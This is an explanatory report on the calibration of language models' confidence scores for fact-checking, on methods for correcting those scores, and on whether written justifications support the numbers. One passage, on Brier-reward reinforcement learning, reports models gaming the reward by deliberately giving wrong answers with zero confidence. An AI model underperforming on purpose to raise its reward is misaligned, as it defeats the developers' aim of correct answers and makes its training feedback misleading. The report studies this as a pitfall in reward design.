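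Yang also tested a system that could answer "uncertain". It declined to judge 6 of the 95 claims and judged 97.8% of the others correctly, yet its ECE rose to 0.051. This is partly because the scoring rule counted every "uncertain" as a wrong answer. The Brier score calculation counted it as 50%, which is more sensible.

Calibration errors are larger on harder claims. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.235 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. The models in that study were systematically overconfident on all three datasets. But Balloli and colleagues describe the models they tested on the TikTok passages as generally well calibrated, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the medical model MedGemma doing best. Both findings can be right because the two studies used different claims, different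 mixes of true and false claims, and mostly different models.

In the largest of these evaluations, Qazi and colleagues tested nine models, now old, on their 5,000 claims in 47 languages. They used "confidence" to mean how often a model gave a definite verdict of true or false. They didn't ask the models for a number because they considered stated confidence unreliable.

Llama-2-7B, a small model, gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o's definite verdicts were up to 89% accurate, but it gave them on fewer than 40% of difficult claims. Qazi and colleagues liken this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability and more competent people underestimate theirs.

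The comparison works better for the small model than for the large one. A flat "true" or "false" suggests near certainty, so a model whose flat verdicts are wrong 40% of the time is overconfident. But a model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily underconfident. Suppose a model is 90% sure about 40% of the claims and 55% sure about the rest, is right at exactly those rates, and gives verdicts only on the first group. It is perfectly calibrated, yet on this measure its "ability" is 90% and its "confidence" is 40%. The annotators also grouped replies containing words like "probably" with non-verdicts, so a well-judged "probably false" counted as a lack of confidence.

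The study is still useful evidence about when models give definite verdicts. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only model tested that was built to reason at length, gave definite verdicts on 72% of claims and got 84% of those right. So it was right on about 60% of all claims, wrong on about 12%, and gave no definite verdict on 28%. The larger models generally gave definite verdicts 22–28% less often on claims from the Global South than on claims from the Global North. The accuracy of GPT-4o's definite verdicts was only 3.9% lower on Global South claims, a difference that could be chance, so giving fewer of them may have been justified. These results don't cover half-truths, because the study left out claims with intermediate ratings.

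### Does longer reasoning help?

Studies of how reasoning affects calibration seem to contradict one another, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare models trained to reason at length with models that aren't, while others let one model reason for longer.

Training a model to reason seems to improve its calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, though the two were almost equally accurate (73% and 72%). The ordinary version put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%.

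Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to how these models consider alternatives and backtrack. Confidence fell when a model thought of another possible answer and rose when it ruled that answer out. Calibration improved steadily as the model reasoned, and it got worse when the researchers removed these steps.

Giving the same model more time to reason has less consistent effects. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. The difference between the last two is smaller than the typical variation between runs. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, began to outpace its accuracy as its reasoning budget grew, but the paper's evidence for a larger Llama model is incomplete.

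*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. Going from low to high reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Any confidence in a wrong answer counts as error, so this is good evidence that longer reasoning can make models more confident in their mistakes. It doesn't show that calibration gets worse overall, because longer reasoning may also raise confidence in correct answers.

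When a model controls how long it reasons, longer reasoning can be a sign of a harder question. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains of reasoning tended to have lower accuracy but also lower stated confidence, and that length had no simple relationship with expected calibration error (ECE).

All of these results are about a model's own answers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) provides the closest evidence on other people's claims. It uses 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists attach a confidence level to many of their findings. Models had to guess whether each statement's level was low, medium, high or very high. The paper numbers the levels from 0 to 3 and compares the models' average with the scientists' average, a simple version of the expected-rating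 test.

Almost every model rated the statements too highly. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its average rating went from 6% too high to 21% too high. On a second set of labels, for how strongly the evidence links substances and exposures to cancer, it went from 16% to 36% too high. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% with more, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The averages show that this model overrated statements more as it reasoned for longer, but they aren't a full test of calibration because they don't check each level separately.

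Web search had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models lack information more than reasoning. But as in the tests by DeVerna and colleagues, a model with search could have copied the answer, because the IPCC prints the confidence level in brackets after each of these statements.

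## Can badly calibrated scores be corrected?

Developers can adjust a score after the model produces it, compute it from other signals, train the model to state better scores, or change the model's internal activations. Some of these methods only improve calibration, while others also help separate true claims from false ones.

### Remapping the scores

If only 75% of the claims that a model scored at 90% were true, a tool can show 75% whenever the model's score is 90%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two standard ways to work out these corrections from claims already labeled true or false.

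Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. For scores that are already probabilities, a common version is:

log-odds of new score = *a* × log-odds of old score + *b*

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A value of *a* between 0 and 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and *b* moves all scores up or down. Temperature scaling is the same formula with *b* fixed at 0.

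Isotonic regression finds the mapping from old scores to new ones that best fits the labels, without assuming a particular curve. The new score can never go down as the old score goes up. If a group with higher scores has a smaller share of true claims than a group with lower scores, the method gives both groups the same new score.

Here are both methods applied to the 100 claims from the previous section:

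| Old score | Share true | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling (*a* = 0.54, *b* = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 32% |

Isotonic regression reproduces the observed shares, so on these claims the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.210. The improvement would probably be smaller on new claims. With only 30 or 40 claims in each group, the observed shares could easily be 7 to 9 points off by chance, and isotonic regression copies these errors. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so chance affects it less, but it fits badly if the real relationship doesn't have the shape it assumes.

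A strictly increasing remap can't improve the ranking of claims because it keeps their scores in the same order. A hoax that scored 90% still ranks above a true claim that scored 60%. The AUROC depends only on which claim scores higher in each pair of one true and one false claim, so it stays at 0.70 in the example. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because merging groups creates ties.

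*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested remapping on models' own answers. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.046 to 0.013 and that of Mistral-7B from 0.044 to 0.010. But it raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.232, while the AUROC stayed at 0.765. GPT-4's ECE after scaling was also 0.232, which suggests a problem with the fitting rather than with either model. Developers should therefore test a remap on labelled claims that they didn't use to fit it.

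A change in the base rate is fairly easy to correct for if the developer knows the new rate. In log-odds, the correction from the previous section changes only *b*. If the share of true claims falls from 50% to 10%, the developer subtracts ln 9, or about 2.2, from *b*. This still assumes that the distribution of scores within each group, true claims and false claims, stays the same.

Scores are harder to correct on new topics. A model can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, so a correction learned on easy claims may push the scores for hard ones in the wrong direction. The only sure way to check whether a correction works on a new topic is to label some claims from that topic as true or false and compare the labels with the corrected scores.

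### Combining certainty with consistency

To rank claims better, a system needs information that the old score doesn't contain. PCC, the method in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, combines two signals, one of which is the internal certainty described earlier. This certainty is 1 if the model's two most likely next words point to the same verdict, and otherwise it is the difference between the total probabilities of "true" and "false", so 80% and 15% give 0.65.

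The other signal is the consistency of the model's reasoning. The model writes one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false. A separate model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that writes "the capital is Canberra" under both assumptions scores high, and one that argues for a different city each time scores low. The score can be misleadingly low, because a model that can answer correctly may still argue for Sydney when prompted to.

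PCC takes the harmonic mean of certainty and consistency. If certainty is 0.9 and consistency is 0.3, the result is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. High certainty therefore can't fully make up for inconsistent reasoning.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro on 187 SciFact claims, PCC cut the ECE from 23.53 percentage points for stated confidence to 12.91. PCC also had a lower ECE than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. The paper attributes this to combining the signals, but its results don't really support that, because consistency alone had a lower ECE than PCC in 9 of the 15 combinations. One of the nine was Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, where consistency alone had an ECE of 10.62 points.

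PCC was also better than stated confidence at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, except with GPT-4o on SciFact. This makes it useful for deciding when to search the web. The full system answers directly when certainty and consistency are both high, and searches extensively when both are low. When certainty is high but consistency is low, it builds a search query from the two explanations that contradict each other most. On HoVER, whose claims need several pieces of evidence, GPT-4o's F1 score for false claims was 0.76 with this system and 0.66 with one that used stated confidence to decide when to search.

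PCC's improvement over stated confidence carries over to new topics better than its scores do. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE under PCC was 13 points on SciFact but 30 on HoVER, so the same score can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different topics. The formula also doesn't account for the base rate, and the paper doesn't test what happens when the base rate changes. Developers who want a probability would have to remap PCC's output too. Using PCC also requires access to token probabilities and many runs of the model for each claim.

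### Scoring each claim separately

Abbasli and colleagues don't need token probabilities. They have GPT-4o-mini split an answer into claims of at most 15 words, then compute a confidence for each one:

confidence = *α* × frequency + (1 − *α*) × verification

Frequency is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim. Verification is the model's stated confidence in the claim or, for open models, an average of the token probabilities. The weight *α* is between 0 and 1, and the team tuned it for each model where it had the data. If 8 of 10 answers contain a claim, the model's stated confidence is 60%, and *α* is 0.5, the result is 70%. The method can then apply Platt or temperature scaling to these numbers.

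On TriviaQA, this gave GPT-4o an ECE of 0.006, against 0.096 for temperature scaling of its ordinary confidence, so the scores matched the observed frequencies better. But they were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.623 instead of 0.765. Their Brier score was also worse, at 0.208 instead of 0.165.

The method did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions and false premises. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412 with this method and 0.118 with temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues explain that the model generates these falsehoods fluently and with high probability, so repeating or rechecking them doesn't expose the error. This weakness matters for a public fact-checking tool because people are likely to ask it about popular misconceptions. A method in which one model cross-examines another to find contradictions had an ECE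 of 0.112.

### Comparing two likelihoods

Srey and colleagues tested a method that never asks the model whether a claim is true. It measures how likely the model would be to write the claim after an instruction describing true statements, and again after one describing false statements. By Bayes' rule:

log-odds that the claim is true = ln P(claim | true statement) − ln P(claim | false statement) + log-odds of the base rate

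The subtraction removes whatever affects both likelihoods equally. For example, a claim in common words has a higher likelihood than one in rare words, whether or not it is true, and the subtraction mostly cancels out this difference.

Suppose the two log-likelihoods are −2.1 and −2.5. The difference is 0.4, so with a base rate of 50% the score is 60%. With a base rate of 10%, the log-odds are 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8 and the score is 14%. The method divides each log-likelihood by the claim's length in tokens and averages over five pairs of instructions, so the score only approximates the probability that Bayes' rule would give.

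Srey and colleagues tested 12 models, using both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, on 48,680 statements in eight languages. Either likelihood alone, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an ECE of about 0.29. The difference between the two likelihoods had an ECE of 0.145, and converting it to a probability with the formula above lowered the ECE to 0.115. The AUROC stayed at 0.689 because the conversion is strictly increasing and so keeps the scores in the same order.

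The average ECE of 0.115 was the lowest of all the methods tested, but it owes a lot to Hindi and Thai:

| Language | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.778 | 0.231 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.581 | 0.248 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.601 | 0.246 |

The scores are best calibrated in the two languages where they are worst at ranking true statements above false ones. Their Brier scores in those languages are close to 0.25, which a program would get by answering 50% every time. The models have little information about these statements, so most scores stay near 50%, and they look well calibrated because half the statements in the test set are true. In the other six languages, a simpler method based on the probability of the whole sentence had a lower ECE.

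The team partly transferred the models' better English performance to Hindi. They trained a small Qwen model so that the difference between the two likelihoods for a Hindi claim matched the difference for its English translation. This needed no Hindi truth labels and raised the AUROC in Hindi from 0.570 to 0.705, still well below the 0.879 in English. They trained a separate add-on for each topic, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would do on new topics.

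This study also varied the base rate, the share of claims that are false, from 10% to 90%. When the formula kept assuming 50%, the ECE rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. With the correct base rate, it fell to as low as 0.04 without retraining. The developers of a public tool would have to estimate that rate from the claims its users enter.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to give better calibrated scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt brings no extra reward.

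Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states a confidence of *q*. The expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is smallest, at 0, when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. The expected reward for a correct answer is *p*, so the expected total is:

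*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

If the model honestly states its probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If *p* is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.43.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Their model had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the usual reward, and was almost as accurate (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the usual reward and 0.40 for the original model. The training therefore helps on new topics, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

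Studies from 2026 found several problems with this kind of training.

A model rewarded only for its Brier score can get a perfect one by deliberately giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding a reward for correctness doesn't always prevent this. If the Brier penalty has a weight of *k*, a model that has a probability *p* of being correct and states *p* as its confidence earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With *k* = 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence earns 0. They prove that the reward is safe only if *k* is at most 1, and report that unsafe rewards led models to answer some questions wrongly in practice. This should be less of a problem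 for a model that only states the probability that a user's claim is true, because it can't make the claim false.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model's confidence scores bunched at the high end. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning only gives feedback on numbers that the model produces, so it rarely teaches the model when to use low ones. In one training run with the Brier reward, the calibration error (ECE) fell, but the scores got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. The reward did better in the paper's final tests, where the average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

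One solution is to first train the model on a wide range of confidence levels. The target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a correct answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. Each confidence level appears equally often in training. This step lowered the ECE with the Brier reward from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. It also raised the AUROC for all five reward methods tested.

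**Conflict with accuracy.** *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training a model for accuracy can conflict with training it for calibration, and proposes separating the two. In tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, this method had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the combined Brier reward on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145), but a slightly higher one on other subjects (0.324 against 0.312). *RL-ARC* (2026) takes another approach and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

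Training on examples, without rewards, can fail for a reason similar to the one behind the bunching. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answer each question ten times, then trained it to state its success rate as its confidence. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions where the most common answer was correct. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model learned nothing about when to state low confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

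A second attempt, which wasn't part of the plan, used all the questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model then almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Its answers were correct 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Replacing those two scores with 22% and 77% would fix the calibration on these questions and keep the better ranking.

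All these experiments train models on their own answers, so none of them shows what happens when the share of true claims changes. A model trained to score claims would probably learn the share in its training set, so its scores would need the same correction as any others.

### Steering the stated confidence

Training may be unnecessary if the model already contains a better estimate than the one it outputs. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

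A model's activations at a given point are a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

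The two directions were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations along one direction therefore barely changes the reading along the other. This fits the idea that the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a number. It doesn't show that the model actively keeps the two apart, because random directions in such a large space are also nearly at right angles. When the test was repeated with ten directions for each signal, the two sets were about as far apart as random ones.

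The relationship also depended on the prompt. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar measured similarities as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", although their prompt asked for the confidence before the solution.

Steering can change the confidence a model states by adding a vector to its activations while it writes. The vector is found by comparing activations for high and low stated confidence on the same questions. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering.

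The full method uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then corrects that estimate with isotonic regression. It next looks up how much steering would make the model state the corrected estimate, and averages the numbers given in 50 steered replies.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
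| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These improvements are large, but steering makes the model output a number that the system has already calculated. Developers who can read the probe could display its corrected estimate directly.

The calibration results also cover only mathematics. A steering vector from mathematics problems raised and lowered confidence on three other datasets, but this doesn't show that the accuracy probe works on them. A fact-checking tool would need a probe for the truth of other people's claims. Its isotonic regression would also depend on the base rate, as any other remapping of scores does.

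### What happens to the justification

Remapping changes the score but not the justification that comes with it. A small change may not matter much, but a base-rate correction can turn 80% into 31%, and the tool would then show "probably false" above a justification arguing that the claim is true. Abbasli and colleagues also leave the wording of the model's answer unchanged when they correct the scores of its individual claims.

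PCC produces explanations for both sides, but not for the final score. Comparing likelihoods produces no explanation. Miao and Ungar get the steered confidence in a separate run from the solution, because steering both together made the model less accurate. A justification would require another request to the model.

Damani and colleagues train a model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, so a new score comes with new text. But the reward depends only on the answer and the score. When the team told the trained model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.09, far below the 0.37 of the model trained with the usual reward. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the written analysis.

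Developers can ask a model to write a new justification for the corrected score. The new text would probably match that score, since TRACE's second model adapted its justification to an altered score in 89% of cases. But if a tool lowers a score from 90% to 75% because a quarter of earlier claims scored at 90% were false, a justification that discusses only the claim would leave out the reason for the change.

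## Does the written justification support the number?

A tool can give a claim a reliability score of 75% even though the written justification explains why the claim is wrong. One way to detect this mismatch is to show someone only the justification and check whether they can roughly guess the score.

### Guessing the score from the text

Developers can turn this into a test:

1. Collect a few hundred scored claims with their justifications. Delete the score from each justification, along with words that restate it, such as "mostly false" or "highly reliable".
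2. Tell a group of readers exactly what the score measures, show them each claim with its justification, and ask them to guess the score.
3. Ask a second group to guess the scores from the claims alone.
4. Compute how far each guess is from the real score. The justifications support the scores if the first group's average distance is small, and clearly smaller than the second group's.

In an invented example of a mismatch, a tool gives 75% to the claim "The city opened bus lanes in March, its transport agency studied them, journeys got faster, and the average commute is now 40% shorter." Its justification is: "The lanes opened in March, and the agency's study found faster journeys. But journeys were only 4% shorter. The 40% figure comes from a misplaced decimal point." Five readers who know that the score should be the probability that the whole claim is true guess scores of 0%, 5%, 5%, 10%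 and 20%. On average, their guesses are 67 points below the tool's score.

Now suppose the tool defines its score as the share of the claim's parts that the evidence supports. Three of the four parts are true, so 75% is right, and readers who know the definition could work it out from the same text. The test therefore depends on step 2, because readers need to know what a number means before they can tell whether the justification supports it. The test also can't show whether the score or the justification is wrong when they don't match. If the study did find a 40% reduction, the high score would be right and the mistake would be in the text.

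When developers test a justification by asking readers to guess the score from it, they should average how far each guess is from the actual score. If they average the guesses themselves, high and low guesses can cancel out and hide how vague the justification is. Suppose a tool scores a claim at 50% and writes "Some evidence supports this, but context matters." Five readers guess 20, 40, 50, 70 and 80. The average guess is 52, but the individual guesses are off by an average of 18 points.

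A justification can also pass by giving the answer away. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) addresses this problem in a related test, which measures how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its output, compared with seeing the input alone. It averages the improvement separately for explanations that reveal the output by themselves and those that don't, then gives the two averages equal weight so that a large number of giveaways can't dominate the result. If 80 explanations reveal the output and improve predictions by 40 percentage points, and the other 20 improve them by 10, the result is 25 points instead of the ordinary average of 34.

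Deleting verdict words from a justification doesn't remove every clue to the score. In their prompt for TRACE's justifications, Chandra and colleagues instruct the model not to repeat the score, but their sample justification for a score of 0.1 includes "Lacks any supporting evidence or credibility." Anyone could guess a low score from this line, yet it would fit any unreliable text equally well. Developers could catch such lines by also asking readers which of several claims a justification belongs to.

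A program, instead of a person, can try to guess the score from the justification. *READER* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, gives a verdict with a written rationale. A simple classifier could predict the verdict well from the rationale, even when explicit label words were masked. However, a definite verdict is easier to recover than a number between 0 and 100.

### How often do they disagree?

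The most direct evidence from fact-checking concerns verdicts, not numbers. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe explanations that start with correct facts but end up contradicting their own verdict. They had ChatGPT rate explanations for "misleadingness", defined as whether an explanation is consistent with the claim's veracity label, with lower ratings being better. On RAW-FC, a collection of professionally fact-checked claims, ChatGPT's own explanations averaged 1.97 when it worked out the verdict without evidence and 1.52 when it was given the correct verdict.

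These averages don't show how many explanations contradicted their verdicts. They also seem to mix coherence with accuracy, because the dataset's veracity labels are the fact-checkers' verdicts. An explanation that fully supports a wrong verdict would then count as misleading.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures coherence more cleanly, but it uses AI answers to medical and scientific questions, not fact-checks. Two judge models decided whether the answers met particular criteria, and they explained each decision. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then audited whether each explanation supported the decision. Its instructions were not to fail an explanation just because it would have graded the answer differently.

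In seven of eight settings, true-or-false verdicts matched their explanations more often than scores from 0 to 10 did. This is probably because one unmet requirement is enough to justify "false", while a score of 6 needs an explanation of how serious the problem is. But scores were more stable when the judge repeated the task, also in seven of eight settings. Part of that advantage comes from the measure, which treats a change from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement and a change from true to false as no agreement.

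In seven of eight settings, explanations also matched the verdict better when the judge gave the verdict first, presumably because it could then write the explanation to fit. Asking about all the criteria in one request made matches much rarer for the smaller judge (about 3 billion parameters) and had mixed results for the larger one (about 20 billion). Developers who use a small model to score many claims at once should check for the same problem.

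The auditor saw the score along with the explanation, which makes this test easier than guessing the score from the explanation alone. Someone who already knows that the score is 6 can often find a way to read the explanation that fits it.

### When a judge finds the error and still scores too high

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) tested models as graders of 224 real high-school mathematics answers. The models analysed each answer before scoring it. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least 2 points in 28.7% of cases. When a second expert graded 50 of the answers, the two experts gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by 2 or more points.

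In one case, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, so the rest of the work used the wrong function. Gemini labelled this a "Major Error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, while the expert gave it 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the result for all of them, and then left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both problems but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the expert gave it 5.

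Gemini's full explanations do support its scores to some extent, although these look like clear mismatches. In the first case, it gave full credit for steps that didn't depend on the mistake and partial credit for later steps that followed logically from it. In the second, it gave 6 out of 7 for one part and 4 out of 7 for the other, for a total of 10. A reader who saw only the words "Major Error" would guess a low score, but would probably guess a high one after reading the whole explanation. Gemini and the experts differed mostly in how many points they deducted for the errors.

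Mao and colleagues similarly conclude that the failure in these two cases was more in scoring errors than in finding them. They chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. But they also reviewed all 64 of Gemini's large disagreements with the experts, and the most common type (26 cases) was about how severely to penalise a mistake. Showing the models two graded answers to the same problem didn't solve this. The two best graders still matched the experts' exact scores less than 40% of the time.

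Fact-checkers also have to decide how much an error matters, such as whether one false figure makes a claim Mostly True or False. If a tool explains what is wrong with a claim but not how much it matters, readers have to work out the score by their own standards.

### Do the digits themselves change the score?

A score should depend on what each level means, not on which digit stands for it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing scales. On a normal 5-point scale, 5 means "excellent". On the reversed scale, 1 means "excellent", and all the descriptions stay the same. To compare the two, the team converted the reversed scores:

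converted score = 6 − reversed score

Suppose a judge rates a summary as good, the second-best level. It should write 4 on the normal scale and 2 on the reversed one, which converts to 4. If it writes 4 both times, the second score converts to 2, which rates the same summary as poor.

Models don't always repeat their scores even on an unchanged scale, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal scale twice. The effect of the reversal is the difference between the two rates of exact agreement. These are the results for five of the seven judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries:

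| Judge | Same score, normal scale twice | Same score after reversal | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Agreement dropped in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The largest drop was 33 points, for Gemma on a 10-point scale. These figures are based on how many scores changed, so a change of one level counts as much as a change of four.

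Random errors explain little of the drop, although a reversed scale is unusual and might have made the judge erratic. The team checked this for GPT-4o mini on some of the summaries. Two runs on the reversed scale agreed 86.6% of the time, but runs on opposite scales agreed only 65.0% of the time. The judge was fairly consistent in each direction but gave different assessments when the scale was reversed.

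None of the five benchmarks tests fact-checking, but one of the SummEval criteria comes close. It covers whether the source text supports a summary's claims, and it was the least affected of the three criteria for six of the seven judges. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose largest drop, about 9 points, was on this criterion. Kim and colleagues suggest that judgements are more robust when the model can check them against something external. If so, scores based on retrieved evidence may be less affected than scores based on a general impression of reliability.

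The choice of scale matters too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to mathematics, science, coding and other tasks on 13 different scales. They converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100 and compared each scale with the one from 0 to 5. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between runs.

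Even the familiar scale from 0 to 100 changed 244 of 2,284 scores (about 11%) by more than 10 points. Rounding can't explain this, because the levels on a scale from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion, and rounding to the nearest level moves a score by at most 10.

Unusual ranges had much larger effects. With a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, an average of 16% of scores differed from the 0-to-5 scores by more than 10 points. With a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the average was 81.5%. A preference for round numbers could explain much of this. If a judge gives a perfect answer a 7 on the second scale, that converts to only 80 out of 100. Such a scale would make no sense in a real tool, but the result shows that a score can differ from the judgement behind it.

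A tool can rely less on the direction of the question by having the model rate both how true and how false a claim is, then averaging the results. If a model rates a claim 75 for truth and 40 for falsehood, the falsehood rating is subtracted from 100 to give 60, and the average is 67.5. In the reversal experiments, this type of averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually slightly. However, it doubles the number of runs and produces two justifications, neither of which explains the average.

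### Right score, wrong reasons

Suppose a model gives the claim about Canberra and Sydney a 2% chance of being true, on the grounds that Melbourne is the capital of Australia. The score is right and the reason supports it, but the reason is false and no expert would give it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure this problem with "rationale consistency". They start with cases where human experts chose the better of two AI answers and explained why, so the measure is about preferences rather than facts. GPT-5 splits the experts' explanation into separate reasons. The tested model lists a fixed number of reasons, for example its top five, before choosing an answer. Another model then compares the two lists and rates each match from 0 to 1. For each case:

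rationale consistency = sum of the match ratings / number of expert reasons

A model's result is the average over all cases. Each of the model's reasons can match only one expert reason, so a single vague complaint can't count several times.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The experts gave four reasons, including that the first answer never named the product and exceeded the character limit. o3's justification included three of these reasons, while o3-mini's included none and instead cited the second answer's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", apparently without counting the characters. Both models got full marks for accuracy, but o3 scored 75% for rationale consistency and o3-mini scored 0%.

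The pattern held more broadly among 19 models. For example, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. Two very different models used to compare the reasons produced almost the same results.

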